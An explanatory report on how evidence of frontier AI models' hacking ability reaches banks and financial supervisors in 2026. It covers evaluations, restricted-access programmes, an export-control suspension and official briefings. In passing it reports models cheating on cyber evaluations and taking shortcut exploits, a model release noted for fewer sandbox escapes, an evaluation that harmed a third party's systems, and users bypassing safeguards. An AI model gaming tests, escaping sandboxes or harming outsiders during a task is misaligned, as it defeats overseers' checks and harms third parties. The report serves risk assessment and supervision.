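# How evidence of AI models' hacking ability reaches banks and their supervisors

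## What has to reach banks, and who is involved?

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, can now find flaws in software and write code that uses them to break in. Banks and the public authorities that oversee them had to take notice on 7 April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, because of this ability, gave it only to selected partners. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), reports that in Anthropic's own tests the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that was 27 years old. Within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on hacking tasks, according to *A Mythos moment?*, written by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues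 (2026) for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Financial institutions run on the same software, but most knowledge of its flaws comes from outside finance and passes through several parties before a bank can use it.

### Three kinds of evidence

People file very different information under "AI cyber risk", and what a bank can do on receiving it depends on the kind.

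*Capability evidence* is evidence of how well a model can carry out attack tasks in general. For example, a government laboratory might report that a new model took over a simulated company network in six attempts out of ten, compared with one in ten for last year's best model. A bank can't patch anything in response, because the result doesn't identify a flaw in a particular system. But it can revisit its assumptions, such as how many days it allows itself to install an urgent patch, or whether a small criminal gang now belongs on its list of capable attackers. It might also bring forward an expensive project to isolate its payment systems from the office network.

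A *vulnerability finding* is a report of a specific flaw in a specific piece of software or system. Suppose a model reads the source code of a free software library that many banks use to process payment files, and finds that an overlong account name lets the sender run commands on the receiving machine. A bank that receives this finding can act the same day. It can check where it runs the library and install the patch or, if there isn't one yet, reject files with overlong names until there is.

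*Threat intelligence* is researched information on who attacks, why and how. For example, a security firm might learn that a criminal group is phoning the help desks of mid-sized Nordic banks, posing as employees who have lost their phones, to reach the screens where staff approve payments. A bank can warn its help desk that afternoon and search its login records for the same pattern. Later it can hire testers to imitate the group in a threat-led test, a controlled and covert attack on the bank's live systems.

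The three kinds of information also need different degrees of secrecy. A laboratory can publish a model's score without showing anyone how to break into a system. A vulnerability finding can help attackers until a patch is out, and threat intelligence loses much of its value once the group being watched finds out. The three are easy to confuse because one kind can be made from another. Anthropic's April announcement was based on thousands of vulnerability findings, but for a reader at a bank it was capability evidence, because it showed that the flaws existed but, apart from a few examples, not where they were. A security chief could have used it to argue for a bigger budget, but could have fixed almost none of the flaws with it.

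### Flaws, exploits and the time between them

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, publishes agreed definitions in its *Cyber Lexicon* (2023). It defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of an asset or control that a threat can exploit. An *exploit* is a defined way of using a vulnerability to breach a system's security, in practice usually a piece of working code. A *patch* is a software revision that removes the flaw.

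The FSB defines a *zero-day* as a previously unknown vulnerability but does not specify who is unaware of it. Security specialists use the term for a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so no patch exists. In this narrower sense, a flaw stops being a zero-day when a researcher privately reports it to the maker, even though every bank that runs the software is still just as exposed.

Each publicly disclosed flaw gets a catalogue number, called a CVE, and a severity score out of 10. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about seven new flaws a day with a score of nine or more in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25, and almost twenty a day after 1 April 2026. The last figure covers only seven weeks, and they caution that such counts also grow with the software industry and the number of people looking for bugs.

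Defenders have long relied on a delay between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, describes in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) how this delay used to arise. Whoever found a flaw told the software's maker first and allowed time for a patch, often 90 days for a severe flaw. Usually only a demonstration that an attack was possible was then made public, so attackers needed more time to build a working exploit and adapt it to a particular target.

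Much of that delay has gone. Analysts at Google put the mean time between the release of a patch and the first attack at 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Their estimate for 2025 is minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out. This average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few zero-days used secretly for a long time can lower it considerably. Adrian and colleagues measure from public disclosure of the flaw instead, and also find that the interval has shortened markedly.

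A patch can also help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The ESRB cites reports that current models can then produce a usable exploit in well under a day.

Meanwhile, defenders have become slower. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025, and organisations patched only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% the year before. SecurityWeek (2026) took these figures from the annual breach report of the telecoms company Verizon. Verizon's and Google's figures come from different samples, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading, but both have worsened.

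AI's contribution to this is less clear. Verizon (2026), in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, says AI helps attackers use known flaws within hours rather than months, but notes that its data predate the latest models. Kutscher (2026), writing for Google's incident-response firm Mandiant in *M-Trends 2026*, does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches, and attributes most of them to ordinary human and systemic failures. These views are broadly compatible, because AI can speed up an attacker who still gets in through an unpatched machine. Either way, the delay was shrinking before Mythos existed.

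### Who holds which piece

Eight kinds of organisation matter, and none of them has the whole picture.

| Party | What it knows that others do not | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI | What its newest model can do, months before release; unpublished flaws the model has found | Which banks run the affected software |
| Independent evaluator, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | How rival developers' models compare on identical tasks | How a real bank's defences would hold up |
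| Software maker, including volunteers who maintain free code | Which versions contain a flaw and when a patch will be ready | Every place where its code runs |
| Bank | What it runs, where, and what stops working if a machine goes down | Flaws that nobody has published; attacks on its competitors |
| Financial market infrastructure (shared systems for paying, clearing and settling) | Who depends on it at which hour, and how long it can stop | Weaknesses inside the institutions that connect to it |
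| Supervisor, such as the European Central Bank (ECB) | How banks compare with each other, and which suppliers they share | Most flaws, until they are public |
| National cyber agency, such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre | Secret intelligence on hostile states; reports from every sector | The inner workings of a particular bank |
| Industry sharing group, such as the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center | What its members are seeing this week, including attacks that never make the news | Anything its members keep to themselves |

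EU supervisors' knowledge of shared suppliers is fairly new. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance, requires institutions to keep registers of their technology contracts. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities used those registers to draw up a list of critical providers, which they published in November 2025, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. No single bank could have compiled the list from its own records. It has 19 names, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

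The registers are weakest on open-source software, where AI models have been finding many flaws. The ESRB warns that the registers might miss dependencies further down the supply chain, including open-source components, and that some institutions do not have to keep a register at all. A supervisor may therefore know which banks buy from Microsoft but not which ones use a particular free library to process payment files.

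Some channels between the parties already exist. British financial regulators consult the National Cyber Security Centre about weaknesses that frontier models open up, as Adrian and colleagues describe. In the preamble to DORA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), legislators ask supervisors to cooperate with the national teams that respond to computer incidents. They also want every financial institution to report incidents to its supervisor through one common framework, and to be free to report serious threats voluntarily. Banks send these reports, mostly about harm already done, whereas an unpublished flaw is first known to an AI developer, a researcher or an attacker, far from the supervisor.

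### Why finance is a special case

Attackers target banks mainly for money. Financial gain motivated 98% of the 1,300 confirmed breaches that Verizon counted in finance and insurance between November 2024 and October 2025, according to American Banker's *Unpatched software is now the top way into banks* (2026). Attackers got in through a software flaw in 22% of these breaches, and an outside supplier was involved in 34%.

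Authorities worry more that banks share so much technology. The ESRB says institutions use the same or very similar software, so a flaw in a popular product exposes many of them at once. It also says a flaw in a supplier's system or an open-source library can spread a compromise to everyone downstream, and how far it spreads depends on the supplier's market share. The ESRB calls the risk *systematic* when attackers hit many institutions independently, and *systemic* when the attacks together damage the financial system's ability to work.

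In a recent American case, a single flaw affected many institutions. Attackers used an unpatched firewall flaw to break into Marquis Software Solutions, a marketing and compliance supplier, and stole the personal data of roughly 824,000 consumers across 80 banks and credit unions. This was much less serious than a halt in payments. The ESRB says that most past cyber incidents in finance stayed local, and it presents its scenarios of wider collapse as hypothetical. The case for systemic danger still rests on how the financial system is structured, and no attack has yet confirmed it.

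The structure does give grounds for concern, because customers can change banks but there is seldom a second system for settling payments between banks. This is why the ESRB singles out market infrastructures as hard to substitute. Adrian and colleagues point to outages at TARGET, the euro area's settlement service, in February 2025 and at the Bank of England's settlement system in 2023. Neither was caused by an attack, but both showed that a technical fault can spill into core markets.

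Adrian and colleagues also consider how far a single break-in can spread. They call the greatest possible extent of the damage its *blast radius*, and the intruder's progress from one machine to the next *lateral movement*. They cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to begin lateral movement, 65% less than a year earlier. A warning passed from a developer to a supervisor to a bank would not arrive within half an hour. Measures that limit the blast radius, such as barriers between parts of the network and tight control over who may log in where, therefore have to be in place beforehand. Capability evidence can help here even without identifying specific flaws, because these barriers also work against flaws that nobody has found yet.

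Common technology also has an advantage, since one patch from its maker can protect every customer. A bank might not be safer with custom software. Adrian and colleagues think AI is less effective against custom systems, but they also note that the smaller vendors who make them tend to patch more slowly.

Installing the patch is also difficult. Instant payment systems run around the clock, so there is no overnight window for maintenance. The ESRB lists other causes of delay, including uptime requirements, mandatory testing before any change, slow suppliers, and legacy systems that were not designed with security in mind. Installing updates too quickly is also risky. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world, and by estimates the ESRB cites, it cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion.

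Left to themselves, banks will probably search too little for flaws they share. Aldasoro and colleagues explain that whoever finds and discloses a flaw keeps only a small part of the benefit. For example, if a search cost €2 million and found a flaw that would have cost each of 50 banks €1 million, no single bank would pay for it, although together they would gain €48 million.

Under Article 50 of DORA, EU financial supervisors can obtain any document or data they consider relevant, inspect premises and summon a firm's representatives for explanations (Advisera, *DORA Chapter 7 Article 50*). They also set deadlines. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the ECB gave banks until 31 October to close AI-related gaps in their defences. But supervisors hold these powers over the institutions they oversee, which ordinarily do not include an AI developer withholding an unpublished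 flaw.

### The question for all eight parties

Banks, supervisors and those who hold the evidence have to settle which evidence goes to whom, how soon, in what form, and with what duty to act on it. Settling one of these tends to make another harder. A bank that hears of a flaw before a patch exists can at least shield the affected machines, but every additional recipient is another place from which the secret can leak, and the EU alone has about 22,000 financial institutions. A summary without technical detail is safe to send but may be too vague to use. If a supervisor orders banks to remove a flaw that has no patch, it is in effect ordering them to switch off a system, possibly one that moves other people's money. If the evidence shows a model's hacking ability rather than a specific flaw, the supervisor may have nothing definite to order.

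## What can an evaluation of a model tell a bank?

An evaluation score is evidence of what a model can do, so a bank can use it only to revisit its assumptions. Which assumptions it should revisit depends on how the evaluators set up the test. A model that solves a security puzzle may not be able to take over a company's network, and a model that takes over a simulated network may have succeeded because nobody was defending it. Much of the public evidence, including the figures that the BIS and the ESRB quote, comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The most quoted figures date from April and May 2026, and AISI has since tested stronger models.

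### Puzzles, simulated networks and exploits

The simplest design is the *capture-the-flag* task. Evaluators plant a weakness in a small system and hide a piece of text, the flag, behind it. A model passes if it finds the weakness and uses it to read the flag. AISI has 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience.

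GPT-5.5 succeeded on the expert tasks 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. The order of the two models means little, though, because the two published figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than the gap between the models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave it 73% in April.

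Each of these tasks tests one skill, whereas an intruder in a company's network has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. To measure this ability, AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which one weakness leads to the next. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which include stealing login details from a browser, breaking into a web application and finally taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

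Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts in April. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also finished "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The version tested in April had failed there every time. AISI had rightly warned against taking that failure as a sign that models were weak against industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range.

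Results on a range depend partly on how much the attacker spends. AISI limits each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven earlier models, found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a 100-million-token attack with Mythos Preview costs $5,000 to $10,000. If six in ten attempts succeed, each takeover costs roughly $8,000 to $17,000. AISI paid only about $85 for a run with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model in February. A criminal gang could afford any of these amounts, but they differ too much to support a precise forecast.

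Neither design isolates the step of turning a known flaw into a working exploit, which matters most to a bank with a patch waiting to be installed. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests this step on 898 real flaws, with 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. Academics designed the benchmark with help from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a description and an input that triggers the fault. It then had two hours to build an exploit that ran its own code with privileges it should not have had.

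Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. Successful attempts took Mythos Preview 55 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 50 minutes. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per attempt, or about $260 per working exploit once failures are included. Some of the 898 flaws can't be exploited in this way. The benchmark's creators told the research group Epoch AI that 60–70% probably can, which would mean Mythos Preview exploited 25–29% of those.

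Those runs had standard defences switched off, such as the randomisation of memory addresses, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict where code and data sit. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful attempts with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded 45 times and GPT-5.5 21 times. Protections that a bank may already have therefore stopped about seven in ten of Mythos Preview's exploits and eight in ten of GPT-5.5's. However, the two-hour limit understates what Mythos Preview can do, because it was still adding successes when the researchers let it run for six hours.

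### How quickly a score goes out of date

AISI also tries to measure the pace of change. It estimates how long each capture-the-flag task would take a human expert, then works out the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that was a 16-minute task. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which raises the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

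The 4.7-month figure describes the period before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both of which then beat the trend. AISI could not tell whether the two models had started a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the others. Its result is still close to the 5.7 months that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, independently found for the period since 2024, using a 50% success rate and ten professional testers (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*).

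By the end of 2026 the spring scores were only a lower bound on what the best models could do. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company network whose design has passed a security review. AISI planted no way in, so the model has to find its own. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the last one, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start.

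AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The December test covered only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't compare them with Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, has improved at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*), but a developer's own tests can't settle how its model ranks against a rival's.

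Banks also need to know when such abilities will reach people no developer has vetted. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without the developer's monitoring and remove its safeguards. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best of them, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on capture-the-flag tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges.

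If that lag had stayed constant, a freely available model would have matched April's Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI declined to predict this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances that open models might take longer to match. AISI's joint assessment with its American counterpart, also in July, found that the newer Chinese model Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models.

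### What the tests leave out

On the spring ranges, nobody watched the network, no software blocked suspicious programs, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. A bank has staff who look for intruders around the clock. If a model tried 400 stolen passwords in a minute, nothing on the range would flag it, but a bank's monitoring system would probably lock the accounts.

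Zero Energy answers the objection that evaluators plant the flaws, but it had no security team either. The best public hint about detection comes from the security company Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on individual network-attack tasks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on tasks that required it to evade detection, compared with 51% for Sol. If this holds more widely, a bank's ability to notice an intruder is weakening more slowly than its ability to keep one out, but two models from one developer are thin evidence for that pattern.

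Evaluations also differ from banks in scale. A large bank runs tens of thousands of machines, and its network often includes decades-old mainframes, systems inherited from mergers and connections to hundreds of suppliers. A model that handles 20 computers might fail in a network of 20,000. But a bigger network also has more forgotten servers and old passwords, so a bank shouldn't count its size as a defence. Another gap is that ExploitGym contains no flaws in Windows, which most bank employees use every day.

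Evaluators don't share a definition of a well-defended system. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can build working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. Irregular tested the same model and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both results may be right if OpenAI and Irregular mean different things by "hardened". A bank using either result should find out what protections the targets had and compare them with its own.

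Some features of the tests make models look more dangerous than they are in public use. AISI and Wang and colleagues both switch off the developers' safeguards. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5 to write an exploit. Models also take shortcuts. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 reached the flag 90 times through a flaw other than the one it had been given. The researchers did not count these as successes, although they might worry a bank more. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a pass doesn't always prove the skill the task was meant to test. Evaluations can also cause harm outside the laboratory. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that one affected a third party's systems in July 2026.

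### How much was new in April?

Critics of Anthropic's April announcement objected that other models could already do much of what Mythos Preview did. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the evidence on both sides. It reports a claim by AISLE, a security start-up, that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. How much this proves depends on how much code the models were given, because someone who picks out the faulty passage from a million lines of code has already done most of the searching for the model.

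Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a free and heavily audited tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Other AI scanners had reportedly been through the code first, which suggests that those scanners were good. The result is probably less relevant to a bank's in-house software, which few outsiders have ever examined.

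Anthropic had claimed progress in both finding flaws and writing exploits, and the evidence is much stronger for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and placed Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months earlier, produced 15 from the same flaws. Anthropic helped to run both models and Mythos Preview had some extra instructions, but these are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

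The critics have a better case about finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded among 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free usage, so the rise may be due as much to spending as to the model. Epoch AI sees the clearer gain in accuracy, because Mythos Preview can test a suspected flaw by building an exploit for it and so raises fewer false alarms.

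The critics' argument gives a bank little reassurance. If cheap models could already find flaws, attackers had that ability before April, and Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not take it away. The change is that attackers now need little time and skill to use a flaw once somebody has found it. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper for supervisors published by the BIS, describes the remaining disagreement as being about how quickly and how extensively frontier AI affects cyber risk.

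### From a score to a decision

The safest conclusions for a bank to draw from an evaluation are about time. ExploitGym puts a model in roughly the position of an attacker who has just found a flaw by comparing a patch with the old code. If a model can often write a working exploit within an hour, a bank that allows itself 30 days to patch a machine exposed to the internet is relying on attackers not to try. The bank can also conclude that its standard protections are worth checking, since such protections defeated most of the exploits in the evaluation.

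A model that takes over the test range "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts does not give an attacker a 60% chance against a bank, because the attacker still has to get in and avoid being noticed. The ESRB treats the range as an official benchmark, on which models from late 2025 completed 34% of the steps on average. It expects that attackers who once lacked the ability will target specific institutions on a fairly low budget. AISI's figures support the claim about the budget, but they can't show that an attack on a specific institution would succeed.

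A bank can learn more about its own exposure by pointing a model at its own systems, because this can reveal specific vulnerabilities to fix. AISI did this with its research platform. Using less than £150 worth of tokens, one model found a chain of five steps by which an ordinary user could reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

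| Result | What a bank may conclude | What it may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks, spring 2026: GPT-5.5 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% | More than one developer's models have expert skills | That either model can combine those skills against a defended bank |
| "The Last Ones", May 2026: Mythos Preview 6 of 10 | An intruder in a small, unwatched network could take it over cheaply | That an attacker has a 60% chance against the bank |
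| ExploitGym, May 2026: 157 of 898, or 45 with standard defences on | Attackers may need only an hour to exploit a known flaw, and standard defences help | That the flaws the models failed to exploit are safe to leave |
| Task length doubling every 4.7 months, February 2026 | Assumptions about attackers need review several times a year | When models will reach a particular level of skill |
| Open-weight lag of 4–7 months, July 2026 | Restricted access buys months of preparation | That the lag will stay the same |
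| Zero Energy, December 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12 | A sound network design is not enough without monitoring | That monitoring and a quick response would fail too |

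## How did findings reach banks and supervisors in 2026?

By running a model against its own systems, a bank can find specific weaknesses to fix, which a laboratory score doesn't identify. In April 2026 very few banks could do this, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose who could use their most capable models. Other banks and most supervisors relied on what officials or better-informed institutions told them. As far as public accounts show, this was mostly warnings and advice.

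### Access to the models

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and launched Project Glasswing, a restricted-access programme that lets selected organisations use the model to look for weaknesses in their own code and in free software that many others depend on. Crisanto and colleagues list JPMorgan Chase as a launch partner, alongside Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Nvidia. By 17 April other Wall Street banks were trying the model, according to a headline that Bruce (2026) links to. The first group had about 40 organisations according to The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws*, and roughly 50 according to Anthropic.

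These partners received the model itself, so a bank that scanned its own payment software had the findings as soon as the scan ended and didn't need to tell anyone outside the bank. A flaw in shared software takes longer to fix, because the bank has to report it to the maker and wait for a patch.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by the start of June. Anthropic separately counted 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source software by 22 May, a number that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, cited in a letter to Parliament in July (Bailey, 2026). The model had flagged these flaws, but people had not necessarily confirmed them. Neither total shows how many of the flaws were in software that banks run. A bank outside the programme would normally learn of a flaw only when the software's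 maker issued a patch, sometimes with help from coordinating efforts such as Gold Eagle.

On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Each new organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, so some waited longer than eight weeks. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code is so widely used that a successful attack on it could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a mid-sized bank with two million customers would affect far fewer, but the company that supplies its core banking software might qualify. The June group brought in more organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, many of them software suppliers.

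Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so the public learned who had access from press reports and from members that identified themselves. In finance, Crisanto and colleagues mention the New York Stock Exchange and Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced its participation, according to SecurityWeek.

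Crisanto and colleagues name 14 of the new countries. Eight are in Europe, including Germany, France, Belgium and Switzerland, and the others are Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. A country's presence on the list does not show that its banks could use the model. Belgium, for example, is home to Swift and NATO, both new members, and either would be enough to put it on the list.

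OpenAI instead released GPT-5.5 to the public and then expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme in which security professionals who verify their identity get fewer refusals when doing authorised defensive work. It also offered GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview to selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained this version mainly to be more permissive on legitimate security tasks and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

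Verified access can still make a practical difference to a bank, because without it a security team building an exploit to confirm a suspected flaw could run into the default filters that stopped GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym. Under OpenAI's scheme, a bank could start with the public model on the day of release and apply for the fuller version later, whereas under Glasswing it had no access until Anthropic let it in.

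OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's approach with its next models, the GPT-5.6 family. It first gave access to a small group of trusted partners and told the US government that they were taking part, while planning a general release within weeks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

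New models also arrived faster than the schemes could grow. Bailey told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in July that a frontier model has a shelf life of two or three months (Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence*, 2026). Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on 9 June, one week after admitting the second wave of partners. Existing partners were to move to the new model, so some of the second wave may hardly have used the old one.

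### The June suspension

On 9 June Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests. Three days later the US government issued an export control directive out of concern that users could bypass those safeguards and use Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. Crisanto and colleagues report that Anthropic responded by disabling both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign users.

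The US Commerce Secretary lifted the directive on 1 July, after Anthropic added a safeguard aimed at the bypass. Before that, the Secretary had allowed about 100 vetted American organisations, including government agencies, banks and infrastructure providers, to use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained restricted. So for part of the 19 days the directive was in force, some American banks could search their systems with Mythos 5 but foreign banks could not.

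The date when foreign partners regained access to Mythos 5 is harder to establish. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, still carries an undated notice under a heading about the lifting of export controls. The text of the notice mentions restored access only for "a set of US organizations". That wording may date from the partial reopening, but it does not establish that foreign partners could log in on 1 July.

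The ESRB's report on frontier AI describes access as still suspended, which fits the second half of June. But the export directive itself had been lifted by 7 July, when PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) covered the report. The ESRB probably finished the text before the directive was lifted, and the report is not evidence of whether access was suspended later in the year.

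A German market infrastructure that began scanning its code with Mythos 5 on 10 June would have had to stop two days later, perhaps before it had finished checking the suspected flaws it had found. Crisanto and colleagues use the term *sovereign access risk* for the risk that a policy decision in one country cuts off institutions in many others. A bank can reduce the risk by keeping a second model available, although a second American model could be subject to the same kind of order.

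### Briefings by officials and by Anthropic

By 17 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had warned bank chief executives about the risks of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The reports that Bruce lists attribute this to unnamed sources. Bruce also lists reporting that the ECB was preparing to question bankers about the model, which suggests that in mid-April some banks knew more about it than their supervisor did.

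Supervisors outside the United States also lacked much first-hand evidence. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, heads the FSB's main committee for monitoring risks. In mid-April, during the IMF and World Bank meetings in Washington, he said the FSB was collecting information from its members so that "everybody is working with the right information" (Claims Journal, 2026). Officials worried that financial systems outside the US were at a disadvantage because they had little access to the model. Macklem said there was no immediate attack or crisis. The exchange began barely a week after Anthropic's announcement, but members could share only what they had, which for many must have been second-hand.

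The British authorities had an advantage here, because AISI had tested the model itself. In May the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank of England and the trade association UK Finance co-chair, brought financial firms and authorities together with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. The group later ran a webinar for regulated firms, and in June it published guidance that the National Cyber Security Centre helped develop. The guidance is labelled "TLP CLEAR", which means anyone may share it.

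Firms met the evaluators between three and eight weeks after the April announcement and received written advice eight to twelve weeks after it. The advice could be public because it concerned preparation in general. Supervisors passed back little of what they learned from individual firms. Bailey told Parliament that a particular firm's preparedness or use of AI tools is supervisory information, which he could describe only in aggregate.

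Even aggregate information about access was limited. At the July hearing, the MP Bobby Dean asked what access firms had to frontier models. Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, answered that firms were testing such capabilities on their own systems, but he didn't say how many firms or which models. He said access matters because defenders typically get the capabilities before attackers do, which gives them time to find weaknesses and prepare to patch faster.

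On 18 May Reuters (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic would brief leading finance ministries and central banks in the FSB. Bailey, who chairs the FSB and runs the Bank of England, had asked for the briefing. An FSB spokesperson said the body welcomed engagement with Anthropic and other firms, but did not confirm a date or an agenda.

The FSB's later publications don't make clear whether the planned briefing took place. The summary of its members' plenary meeting in London on 1 June notes concern about frontier models and warns that rushed or poorly executed patching could add to the problems, but it doesn't mention a presentation by Anthropic (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Bailey told MPs on 14 July that he had talked to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about how surprised the company had been by the model's advances, but he didn't refer to a briefing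 of the FSB. On 31 August the FSB announced his letter to G20 finance ministers warning about AI and cyber risk, again without mentioning a briefing (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Members may have met Anthropic in private, since such bodies often say little about closed sessions.

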